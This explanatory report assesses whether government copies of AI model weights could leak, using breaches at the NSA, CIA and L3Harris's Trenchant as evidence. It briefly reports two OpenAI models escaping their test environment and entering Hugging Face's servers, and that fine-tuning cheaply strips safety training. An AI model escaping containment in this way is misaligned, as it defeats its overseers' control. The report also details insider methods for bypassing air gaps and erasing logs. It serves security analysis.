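# Would a Government Copy of AI Model Weights Leak? Evidence from Breaches of Intelligence Agencies and Other Government Custodians

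## Government copies of model weights and the ways they could escape

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. In practice, a large language model is a very long list of these numbers and a short program for combining them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Most companies that train the most advanced models therefore keep the weights secret and sell the model's answers rather than the model.

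Governments have begun to want AI models' weights as well as their answers. A government copy is a full set of a model's weights on hardware that a government or its contractor controls. Each copy adds a place from which the weights could be stolen. A leak is any unauthorised copy that leaves the control of the custodian, the organisation responsible for keeping the weights secret. This includes copies that are posted online, sold, or secretly taken by another state.

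Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the largest of Meta's LLaMA models of 2023, with 65 billion weights, takes up about 130 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes, or 500 gigabytes if each weight were rounded to half a byte, with some loss of quality. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox and take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder than moving it, but the rounded version would fit in the memory of one server with eight high-end AI chips, which many companies and any state could buy or rent.

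A thief with the file also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers run many of these on their own servers, where they screen requests and answers with separate software, log what customers do and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. The stolen file keeps the effects of this training, but further training can undo them. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to a 70-billion-weight Meta model with one graphics processor and less than $200.

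A government's version may already refuse fewer requests. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A freedom-of-information lawsuit revealed the request. OpenAI may not have supplied exactly what the military asked for. Still, people who study weapons or plan cyber operations have obvious reasons to want fewer refusals, and anyone who stole their copy would get the same compliant model.

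Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. A developer can patch or withdraw a model that it runs itself, but it can't control a file on someone else's computer. The custodian may also take a long time to notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place.

### Who holds the file

Officials can use an advanced model without holding its weights, and much of the public discussion blurs the difference. Three arrangements are worth separating.

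The most direct arrangement puts the weights on government hardware, which always creates a government copy. The agency, or the contractor that runs its site, looks after the machine, chooses the administrators and is responsible for any loss.

Under another arrangement, a vendor runs the weights in a cloud that the government has accredited for sensitive work. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, described a July 2026 plan for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and Leidos, a defence contractor, to run CoreWeave's cloud for US intelligence and defence inside data centres accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. Weights on such machines count as a government copy, because a contractor controls the hardware on the government's behalf, but their security depends largely on the vendor. Systems for less sensitive work are harder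 to categorise. Sandia National Laboratories gave its staff a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions in May 2024 and, according to Sandia Lab News, set up its own instance of ChatGPT in a separate "box" in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A private instance may not have its own copy of the weights, because a cloud company can serve many customers from the same stored file.

In the remaining arrangement, officials use or test the model through an interface. They send questions and receive answers while the weights stay with the developer or its usual cloud host, so the government has no copy. An attacker who broke into the agency would not find the weights, but could steal the questions, the answers and perhaps the login, and could use the login to collect more answers for training an imitation of the model.

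### The copy at Los Alamos

The clearest known government copy is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement on 30 January to install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) named Microsoft as a deployment partner, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported the same terms.

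Seven months later, on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was now running o3, one of those models. A statement from NNSA (2025) referred only to the o-series. Researchers from three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia, and Lawrence Livermore in California) share the machine. They use it to study how plutonium ages and to work on guardrails against biological threats, among other things. The number of users is not public; the 15,000 scientists OpenAI mentioned are the staff of the national laboratories in general.

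*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article (Keating, 2026), reports that OpenAI staff brought the weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. This is best treated as a credible second-hand report. The story is plausible because carrying drives by hand avoids sending the file over a network, but Keating did not visit the laboratory until January 2026 and named no source for this detail. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory described the delivery in its announcements, and no first-hand account appears to be public.

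The date when Venado moved to a secure network matters more than the briefcases that carried the weights. According to Vox, scientists first used the model for a wide range of research, and the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network only in August. If so, the o3 weights spent about three months on a less protected network. The laboratory's own wording would also fit an earlier move, which would mean a shorter gap or none.

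Little is public about how the laboratory guards the file now. The network is classified, and Vox described the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet (an air gap). OpenAI promised a selective review of use cases and safety advice from its own researchers with security clearances. Those measures govern what people ask the model to do, but who can copy it depends on whether the laboratory encrypts the file, who holds the keys and how many administrators can read it. The announcements cover none of this, nor what happened to the drives. An ordinary user at Sandia or Livermore presumably sees a chat window and has no access to the weights, so the number of people who could leak the model may be far smaller than the number who use it.

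By late 2026 o3 is an old model, and someone who stole it would gain little over the models anyone can download. The case is evidence that a developer will give a weapons laboratory the weights of one of its leading models, and that the laboratory will accept them. The larger risk is the theft of later models installed on such machines.

### Other copies, and what the testing framework covers

Los Alamos probably does not hold the only government copy of model weights, but firm information about others is scarce. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had placed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud for US intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet. If so, that copy is in an accredited cloud and is older than the one on Venado. An August 2026 fact sheet from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still listed Venado among the lab's strengths in AI. NNSA (2026) has announced two more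 supercomputers for the site, Mission and Vision. Vox reported that both are designed for AI and that one is meant for weapons research. It is not public whose models they will run.

Reports about Anthropic's Mythos model show how hard it can be to tell whether a government has a copy of a model's weights or only access to the model. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that the company and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems. Those tests could have run on Anthropic's servers, a vendor's classified cloud or agency hardware. In the same month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the National Security Agency could no longer use the newest version. Losing access this way suggests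 that the agency was using a hosted service, but the White House can also forbid an agency to use a copy it already has. Neither report establishes that the government has a copy of the weights.

The US framework for testing new models could produce many more government copies of weights, or none. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, already has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An executive order of June 2026 goes further, calling for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government "access" to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. Access could mean using the model through an interface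 or receiving its weights. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the order leaves safeguards for model weights to be settled during implementation. The need for safeguards suggests that officials might hold the weights, but a developer's own copy also needs protection when outsiders test the model.

The public record does not settle whether testers receive model weights or only access to the models. The administration's framework might answer this, but it was still unreleased in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the text in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* also lists as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

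### Routes of escape

A government copy could leak in four main ways.

- **Insider.** Someone with authorised access, such as a system administrator or a contractor's technician, copies the file and takes it out.
- **Intrusion.** An outsider breaks into the network and sends the file out, a step called exfiltration. An air gap makes both halves of this much harder, though a spy or a carried drive can bridge it.
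- **Supplier compromise.** The attacker enters through a vendor's software, service or credentials. A supercomputer depends on many vendors, and in an accredited cloud the vendor runs the whole machine.
- **Mishandling.** Nobody intends a theft, but someone loses a drive, leaves a spare copy on a weaker system, or discards a disk without wiping it.

These routes overlap in practice. An employee's careless spare copy may be what an intruder eventually finds.

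How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each grade with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop attackers of that grade.

| Attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Protection that should stop it |
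|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professional | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading state agency | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operation by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

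Each security level is defined by the attackers it can stop, so a government label such as "classified" does not correspond to a particular level. A classified network might keep out every criminal group and still be breached by a determined foreign intelligence service or by one of its own administrators. A state might also mount an OC5 operation to steal a leading model's weights, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build SL5.

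Nevo and colleagues also catalogued 38 distinct ways to attack weights, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy. They advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely watched systems. A government copy goes against that advice, but it is not necessarily less secure than the developer's, because a developer has to serve its model to customers over the internet and an air-gapped laboratory does not. Suppose the developer's copy has a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, the government's has a chance *q*, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one leaks is then *p* + *q* − *pq*. The government copy therefore adds some risk whenever *q* is above zero, but very little if *q* is much smaller than *p*. Most of the disagreement about government copies is about the size of *q*.

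### What has leaked so far

Model weights have leaked before, though no leak from a government is publicly known. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model made by Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the weights got out through people the developer had given them to, and neither case seems to have involved a break-in at the developer. A government with a copy would also be a recipient. The comparison is limited, however, because no one had vetted these recipients the way a weapons laboratory vets its staff. Meta relied on little more than a licence agreement, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its model quite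 openly.

Outright theft is rarer on the record. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. Strictly speaking, NovelAI is an exception. This small company, which sells story and image generators, disclosed a breach of its code repositories in October 2022, and its image model then circulated online. The finding still appears to hold for the leading general-purpose models in late 2026. In that year's closest incident, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Entering a server is not the same as stealing weights from it, but the incident adds AI systems to the list of possible intruders. The lack of confirmed thefts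 offers little reassurance, because a state that had copied a leading model would have every reason to keep it secret.

There are too few cases involving model weights to estimate a leak rate, and none from a classified site, so the evidence has to come from other secrets that governments have held. Inquiries into past breaches explain in detail how particular thefts happened, but they cover only thefts that someone noticed. Records of network intrusions show how far outsiders have got into agencies and their suppliers, but often not what they took. Auditors, including the inspectors general inside US agencies, find weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them, and test attacks show whether a skilled team could. Engineering analysis is needed to judge how much of this evidence, which concerns documents and hacking tools, also applies to a file of a terabyte or more. Leak statistics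 come closest to a rate, but they are also the evidence most distorted by undiscovered thefts.

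## The Shadow Brokers and the theft of NSA hacking tools

Hacking tools are among the closest things to model weights that governments have lost, because both are files that work for whoever holds them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers for the US government. Within a year, other states' hackers had used some of the tools in two of the most costly computer attacks on record. The US government has never publicly explained how the group got the files.

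### Why an intelligence agency stores exploits

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed, such as running an intruder's program. The most valuable exploits use flaws that the software's maker does not know about, called zero-days because the maker has had zero days to fix them. Once the maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, and the exploit stops working on every computer that installs the patch.

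An agency that spies through computers therefore needs many exploits and has to keep them secret. Its targets use different phones, firewalls and versions of Windows, and any update can disable a tool. *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a November 2017 New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that the NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit examined every Windows update and new iPhone for flaws. The unit kept its software in ready-made kits. When the kits leaked, hundreds of people could have been the source.

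While the NSA keeps a flaw secret, hospitals and companies that run the same software remain vulnerable to anyone who finds the flaw or steals the exploit. The NSA said that it had told the industry about more than 90% of the flaws it found and kept only the most valuable. It kept one in Windows, which it attacked with an exploit called EternalBlue. Nakashima and Timberg reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that some officials had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

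### From the first post to NotPetya

The Shadow Brokers announced themselves on Twitter on 13 August 2016. They posted a free sample of tools for breaking into firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, and offered a second, encrypted archive to the highest bidder. The sample was genuine, and Cisco, which makes some of the firewalls, confirmed within days that one exploit used a flaw it had not known about. The auction seemed less credible, because losing bidders would not get their money back and the group promised to release more files to everyone if bids reached a million bitcoins, then worth over $500 million. The auction raised about two bitcoins, or little more than $1,000.

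Over the next few months the group called off the auction, asked the public for money and then offered the tools for direct sale. In January 2017 it advertised a set of Windows tools. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited on 14 March. The company did not say who had reported the flaw, but Nakashima and Timberg wrote that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, along with other Windows exploits and DoublePulsar, a program that gives hidden access to an infected computer.

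EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It could run code on another machine without a password or any action by the user, so one infected computer could infect the next. WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May, used it to spread by itself, encrypting the files on each computer it reached and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, and the US government later blamed North Korea. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and the health department estimated the cost to the service at £92 million. The worldwide damage is much less certain. Cyence, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated it at up to $4 billion, while other groups estimated hundreds of millions.

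NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began with a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no working way to recover their data. The best-known damage estimate, more than $10 billion, came from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed it to Andy Greenberg of Wired in 2018, but the White House did not publish the calculation. Losses at individual companies are easier to check. FedEx reported that the attack on its European subsidiary had cost $300 million, and US prosecutors in 2020 put the combined losses of that subsidiary and two other victims at nearly $1 billion.

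The leak does not account for all of this damage. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could reach computers that already had Microsoft's patch. It would probably have done serious harm without any NSA tool. WannaCry depended far more on EternalBlue than NotPetya did.

Both attacks also came after Microsoft released the patch, WannaCry by 59 days and NotPetya by 105. Anyone who had installed it was safe from EternalBlue itself. The warning to Microsoft may have prevented much worse damage, but there is no similar remedy for stolen model weights.

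### What is public about the source

Fifteen months after the first post, NSA and FBI investigators still did not know whether an outsider had hacked the agency, an insider had leaked the files, or both, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. One clue was that none of the published files dated from after 2013. Another was that the kits were complete, which suggested that someone might have carried them out on a thumb drive. Other files were unrelated to the kits and seemed to come from different times. They included slide presentations, a manual for an old Windows hacking system and material about an operation against Swift, the network banks use to send payment messages.

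A rival explanation was that the NSA had mislaid the tools itself. Hackers often work through other people's computers to hide where an attack comes from, and they sometimes leave tools behind on them. Menn and Walcott of Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were looking at such a mistake, which an NSA employee or contractor had made about three years earlier and admitted soon afterwards. The agency watched for signs that anyone else was using the tools, saw none, and did not warn the companies whose products were at risk. This would explain the firewall tools in the first sample quite well, but not the slides, which no hacker would need during an operation. The group may have gathered its collection from more than one place.

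US officials strongly suspected Russia, partly because the Shadow Brokers released the files slowly, much as Russian hackers had released stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016. That helps identify who published the files, but not how they left the NSA's control. A Russian agency could have stolen them from the NSA's network, bought them from an insider or found them on a badly secured computer, and these would be very different failures by the NSA.

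The dates limit the detection lag, the time between a theft and its discovery. Nobody could have copied the newest file before 2013, so at most about three and a half years passed between its theft and the first post. The NSA may have noticed before the post. If the Reuters account is right, it knew about one exposure almost at once but misjudged the consequences.

### Martin and Pho

The search for the Shadow Brokers' source drew attention to two men who had worked in Tailored Access Operations and taken classified material home. Nobody has publicly shown that either man supplied the group, knowingly or not.

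Harold Martin, a contractor, worked for at least seven companies and held security clearances up to the highest level. From the late 1990s until August 2016 he took home paper and digital files and kept them in his house and car, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that agents found storage devices and documents that prosecutors put at 50 terabytes. Prosecutors charged him with 20 counts of wilful retention of national defence information. He pleaded guilty to one, and in July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

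Martin was an obvious suspect because his hoard included much of what the Shadow Brokers had, and the timing of his arrest added to the suspicion. In August 2016, about half an hour before the Shadow Brokers' first post, someone using a Twitter account that investigators traced to Martin sent cryptic messages to researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky passed the messages to the NSA, according to Kim Zetter's reporting in Politico, summarised in Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019). But the Shadow Brokers kept posting for more than a year while Martin was in jail, so he did not write those posts. Prosecutors never found proof that he had shared anything with anyone, and his lawyers described him as a hoarder. Somebody may have stolen from his collection.

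Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, developed software for the same unit. Between 2010 and March 2015 he took home highly classified material on paper and in digital form. The Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* records that he pleaded guilty to one count of wilful retention and received a 66-month prison sentence in September 2018. A prosecutor said his conduct had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives.

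Press reports went further than the court case, saying that Russian hackers had taken NSA tools from Pho's home computer, which ran Kaspersky's antivirus software. In late 2017, Kaspersky published its own account, which did not name the computer's owner. It said that in 2014 its software had automatically uploaded an archive of NSA code from a home computer in the United States, and that the company's founder had ordered staff to delete it. It also said that a pirated copy of Microsoft Office had installed a backdoor on the same computer, so other people could have accessed it too. The company denied giving the files to anyone. If Kaspersky's account describes Pho's computer, his files were outside the protection of the NSA's network, on a machine that a criminal could access.

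Even if neither Pho nor Martin had anything to do with the Shadow Brokers, both cases count as leaks. They also bear on how well an agency can prevent theft by insiders. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a large collection of documents in 2013, the agency spent millions of dollars on new technology and stricter rules to guard against insiders. Pho still went on taking material for almost two years after Snowden's theft, and Martin for three. In Martin's case, the decisive tip seems to have come from a foreign company rather than the agency's own monitoring.

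### Tools that other states already had

Another hacking group was using an NSA tool before the Shadow Brokers published any. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a group that other researchers have linked to the Chinese state, had used a version of DoublePulsar by March 2016. This was five months before the Shadow Brokers' first post and more than a year before they published DoublePulsar. Buckeye installed it with its own exploit tool on targets that included organisations in Hong Kong and Belgium.

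Symantec thought it most likely that Buckeye had built its tool from traces of an NSA attack, perhaps by recording the attack's network traffic. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the one that later leaked, and Symantec saw no sign that the group had the framework the NSA used to launch its exploits. Someone who had stolen the agency's whole collection of tools would presumably have had both the leaked version and the framework. Symantec could not rule out that Buckeye had broken into a poorly protected NSA server or received the tools from an insider, but it found less support for either explanation.

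In February 2021, Check Point, another security company, described a second case. It involved a Windows exploit that Lockheed Martin's security team had caught and that researchers had attributed to APT31, a Chinese hacking group. Microsoft had patched the flaw in March 2017 after Lockheed Martin's discovery. Check Point named the exploit "Jian", compared it with the leaked NSA files, and concluded that APT31 had copied it in 2014 from an NSA exploit called EpMe, which dated from 2013 or earlier. APT31 had used its copy from at least 2015. Check Point suggested that the group might have captured EpMe when the NSA attacked a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that both were monitoring. It also left open the possibility that APT31 had attacked the NSA's own infrastructure.

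An agency can lose a hacking tool by using it, even when its own network is secure. An exploit has to reach the target's computer, where a skilled target can record it, so some loss of this kind is normal. The target captures only the tool used against it, whereas a thief who reaches the agency's store can take the whole collection, including tools that nobody has used yet and the manuals that explain them.

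Weights on a government server are much less exposed to capture in use than hacking tools are, because the model sends out answers while the file stays on the server. Buckeye and Jian are therefore weak evidence about whether a government copy would leak, and counting them as thefts from storage would overstate the rate of such thefts. The comparison is closer if a government installs weights on equipment that an enemy could seize, such as a vehicle or a server at a forward base.

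The two cases matter mainly because they suggest that other losses may have gone undetected. Neither Chinese group published what it had. The public learned about Buckeye's tool three years after its first known use and about the origin of Jian some seven years after APT31 made it, in both cases because a private company happened to compare the right files. Both comparisons relied on the Shadow Brokers' release, without which Symantec and Check Point might never have recognised the tools as the NSA's.

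### The theft at Trenchant

A more recent theft is much better documented because the thief confessed. Peter Williams, an Australian who had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, later ran Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits for the US government and selected allies. On 29 October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets and admitted selling eight exploit components to a Russian broker. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

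Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, but Williams, an authorised user, copied code from it onto a portable hard drive, according to court papers described in Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). He did this in Washington and in Sydney, then moved the code to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to the buyer. He also had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity and logs on the network, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

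Williams first approached the broker in April 2022, but Trenchant did not learn that some of its code had reached a foreign broker until the FBI told it in October 2024, about two and a half years later. The company opened an internal investigation and had Williams oversee it. The investigators found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. The company later dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, who denied taking anything. In June 2025 Williams signed a further contract, worth $500,000, and he delivered the code days before an interview with the FBI. In that interview he described how an insider would probably have stolen the code, and when agents confronted him in August, he admitted using that method.

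The Williams case closely matches one way that weights could leave a government site, through a senior insider with administrator's access and a reason to want money. However, Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could sell without government permission. If so, the case is better evidence about contractors than about classified agency networks, where the rules on portable drives may be stricter. But contractors will hold some government copies, and the head of a laboratory's computing division could be as hard to suspect as Williams was.

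The cost of the theft is uncertain. The Justice Department put the contractor's loss at $35 million, a figure based on Williams's own estimate for two of the eight tools. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* reported that in May 2026 the court set total restitution at $11.3 million. Neither sum includes harm to people whose devices were attacked with the tools.

Investigators have partly traced where the exploits went. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), the US Treasury named the buyer as Operation Zero, a Russian company that trades in exploits, and said the company had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams sold the Russians at least one more tool after recognising some of his code in the hands of a South Korean broker.

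A kit of 23 iPhone exploits, described in March 2026 in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), has a plausible but unproven link to Williams's sales. Google first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, in use by a customer of a surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reported that researchers thought the kit might have begun as a US capability. The dates overlap with Williams's sales, and a Russian buyer would fit. But Google said it was unclear how the kit had spread and did not connect it with Williams or Trenchant, and prosecutors have not said which devices his tools attacked. Whatever its origin, the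 kit shows how quickly such tools can spread, since spies and then ordinary criminals were using the same code within about ten months.

### What a case without a public inquiry can show

The published files alone show that a large part of the NSA's collection of hacking tools leaked, and outsiders were using the tools within weeks of their release. The agency had good reason to protect the collection and more expertise in computer intrusion than almost any other custodian. The case is strong evidence that even a leading intelligence agency cannot be assumed to keep a valuable file safe.

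The Shadow Brokers case is much weaker evidence about how secret files leak than about whether they do. An insider with a thumb drive, an intrusion into the NSA's network and tools left on an outside server all remain possible, and each calls for a different defence. Strict control of portable drives, for example, would not protect tools left on a forgotten server. The NSA may have secretly reached a conclusion and fixed the weakness, but outsiders can't assume a repair that nobody has described. An estimate of the risk to weights should therefore count the case as a leak by an unknown route.

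Tailored Access Operations had two known leaks between 2010 and 2016 if the Shadow Brokers got everything from Martin's or Pho's collection, and at least three if they had another source. The public might not have learned of any of them if the Shadow Brokers had kept quiet and prosecutors had not brought charges. The CIA lost its own hacking tools in the same period, in the breach known as Vault 7, and part of its internal inquiry did become public.

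## Vault 7: the CIA's inquiry into its largest data loss

The CIA lost its hacking tools in April 2016, four months before the Shadow Brokers' first post. It found out on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to release the material under the name Vault 7. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA developer, of the theft. We know much more about how the files got out than in the NSA's case, from the trial records and the published part of the inquiry. An employee took them from an air-gapped, top-secret network, the kind of network where a government might keep model weights.

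### How the inquiry became public

The main source is the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal memo to the agency's director dated 17 October. Prosecutors put parts of it into evidence at Schulte's first trial in February 2020. Inner City Press, a news site, fought for the release of those parts and published them, according to an emptywheel blog post quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security* (2020). In June 2020, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, obtained the redacted excerpt from the Justice Department and republished it, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. He wanted Congress to reconsider the intelligence agencies' exemption from civilian cybersecurity rules. Few people had noticed the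 first publication, but newspapers covered the findings this time.

The task force finished seven months after the first release and more than two years before the first trial. It called its view of the scope and timing of the loss "educated assumptions". The trial evidence is more exact on several points.

### A closed network run by its users

The Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI), the part of the CIA that breaks into foreign computers, built its tools on a network called DevLAN. Jeremy Weber, a developer who helped run part of it, described the network to the jury in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2020). DevLAN was top secret and was not connected to the internet. About a hundred people used it, nearly all of them developers. They worked in locked vaults inside a building with armed guards, and could not bring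 in phones or other personal electronics.

Most of what WikiLeaks published came from two programs on DevLAN. Confluence held a staff wiki, and Stash held source code. A separate support branch ran the network, but it was understaffed and had nobody qualified to administer these programs, so developers did it on top of their own work. In 2015 the job passed to Weber, who asked Schulte, then a friend, to help.

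Neither man wanted the extra work, and about once a month staff discussed handing it to the support branch. The branch eventually hired someone to do it, but that person left after a couple of weeks. Schulte had set up the programs to send daily backups to a folder on a storage server. Ordinary users could not reach that folder, but the programs' administrators could open it like any other.

### The warning signs and the theft

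Schulte had been quarrelling with another developer for months, and in March 2016 managers moved him to a different branch. Around this time he went to a meeting with a contractor after his branch chief had told him not to come. In April he used his administrator privileges to restore his control of a project he had lost in the move. Weber saw the change in the log files and reported it. CCI's leaders warned Schulte and ordered administrator privileges moved from the developers to another division.

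The lockout took place on 16 April. Patrick Leedom, a forensic witness for the prosecution, testified in the *200212 Schulte Trial Transcript* (2020) that someone had deleted all the login keys on the Confluence server that day, replaced them with a single new key and changed the administrative password. However, Schulte had secretly opened an administrator's session on one of the servers before he lost his privileges, according to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. He also kept his job and his access to the network.

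Prosecutors said he used this session on 20 April, after other developers had left the office. Confluence ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state an administrator can save as a "snapshot" and later restore. Alexa O'Brien's notes on the forensic testimony (2020) give the order of events. At about 5:30 pm Schulte saved a snapshot of the machine, then returned it to its state on 16 April, which gave him back the access he had lost. At 5:43 pm, when prosecutors believed he was copying the archive, a backup dated 3 March was opened for the last time. At 6:51 pm he restored the 5:30 snapshot, so that the machine looked as it had before he started, and he deleted log files.

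Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, using software that hides a sender's identity, and wiped its drives on 5 May.

### What each weakness contributed

The CIA task force called day-to-day security at CCI "woefully lax" and listed particular failures. They mattered at different points in the theft.

Historical data stayed open to users indefinitely, which made the copying quick. Schulte could copy one old backup instead of collecting thousands of files from the live programs. Weber testified that the Confluence pages WikiLeaks published stopped at a certain date, as they would if they came from such a backup. If CCI had kept its backups where the programs' administrators could not read them, a thief would have had to take the material from the live systems, which is slower and easier to notice.

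CCI had also failed to compartment most of its sensitive tools, that is, to keep them in separate stores for separate groups of people. This made the loss much larger. DevLAN had some internal limits, and Weber said that not everyone in the group had access to everything that leaked. But these limits were permissions, which an administrator of Confluence and Stash could get around. A developer who worked mainly on tools that required physical access to a computer was therefore able to take other branches' work too.

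The data still had to cross the air gap, and CCI had no effective controls on removable media such as thumb drives and discs. The ban on personal electronics depended on people obeying it or guards catching them. Developers usually delivered finished tools to the CIA's operators on CDs, so discs were also part of normal work. Emptywheel wrote that the trial evidence showed Schulte putting outside CDs and thumb drives into his workstation. In their summary of the case, prosecutors did not specify which device carried the archive out. Schulte was the main developer of Brutal Kangaroo, a set of CIA tools for getting data out of air-gapped networks on thumb drives.

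The theft went unnoticed mainly because DevLAN had no user activity monitoring. DevLAN did keep logs, and Weber had used them to catch Schulte's earlier abuse, but the server had no robust audit system and Schulte could delete records of his actions. He would have found it much harder to erase records that monitoring software had sent to a separate team. The task force thought that monitoring and better auditing could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. Prevention seems the least certain, because someone would have had to see the alert and stop Schulte before he left the building that evening.

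Shared administrator passwords weakened the lockout and made it harder to prove who was responsible. Schulte's branch kept passwords on a page that all its members could read. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist working for the defence, said that one of these passwords would have given a colleague of Schulte's access to the backups on the day of the theft, and that it had worked before and after 16 April. emptywheel's *Steve Bellovin Weighs in on the Schulte Mistrial Request* (2020) quoted this argument but pointed out that the defence had known about the password for over a year. If Bellovin was right, changing the keys had closed only one way in. The prosecution's version of the theft does not depend on this password, so the password may have mattered more for raising doubt in court than for gaining access.

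### Three trials and a 40-year sentence

The first jury convicted Schulte in March 2020 of contempt of court and lying to investigators, but could not agree on the theft. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press records that a second jury convicted him of the espionage and hacking charges in July 2022. In August 2023 the judge dropped an obstruction charge and upheld the other eight counts, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In September 2023 a third jury convicted him of offences involving child sexual abuse images, which the FBI had found on his computer while investigating the leak.

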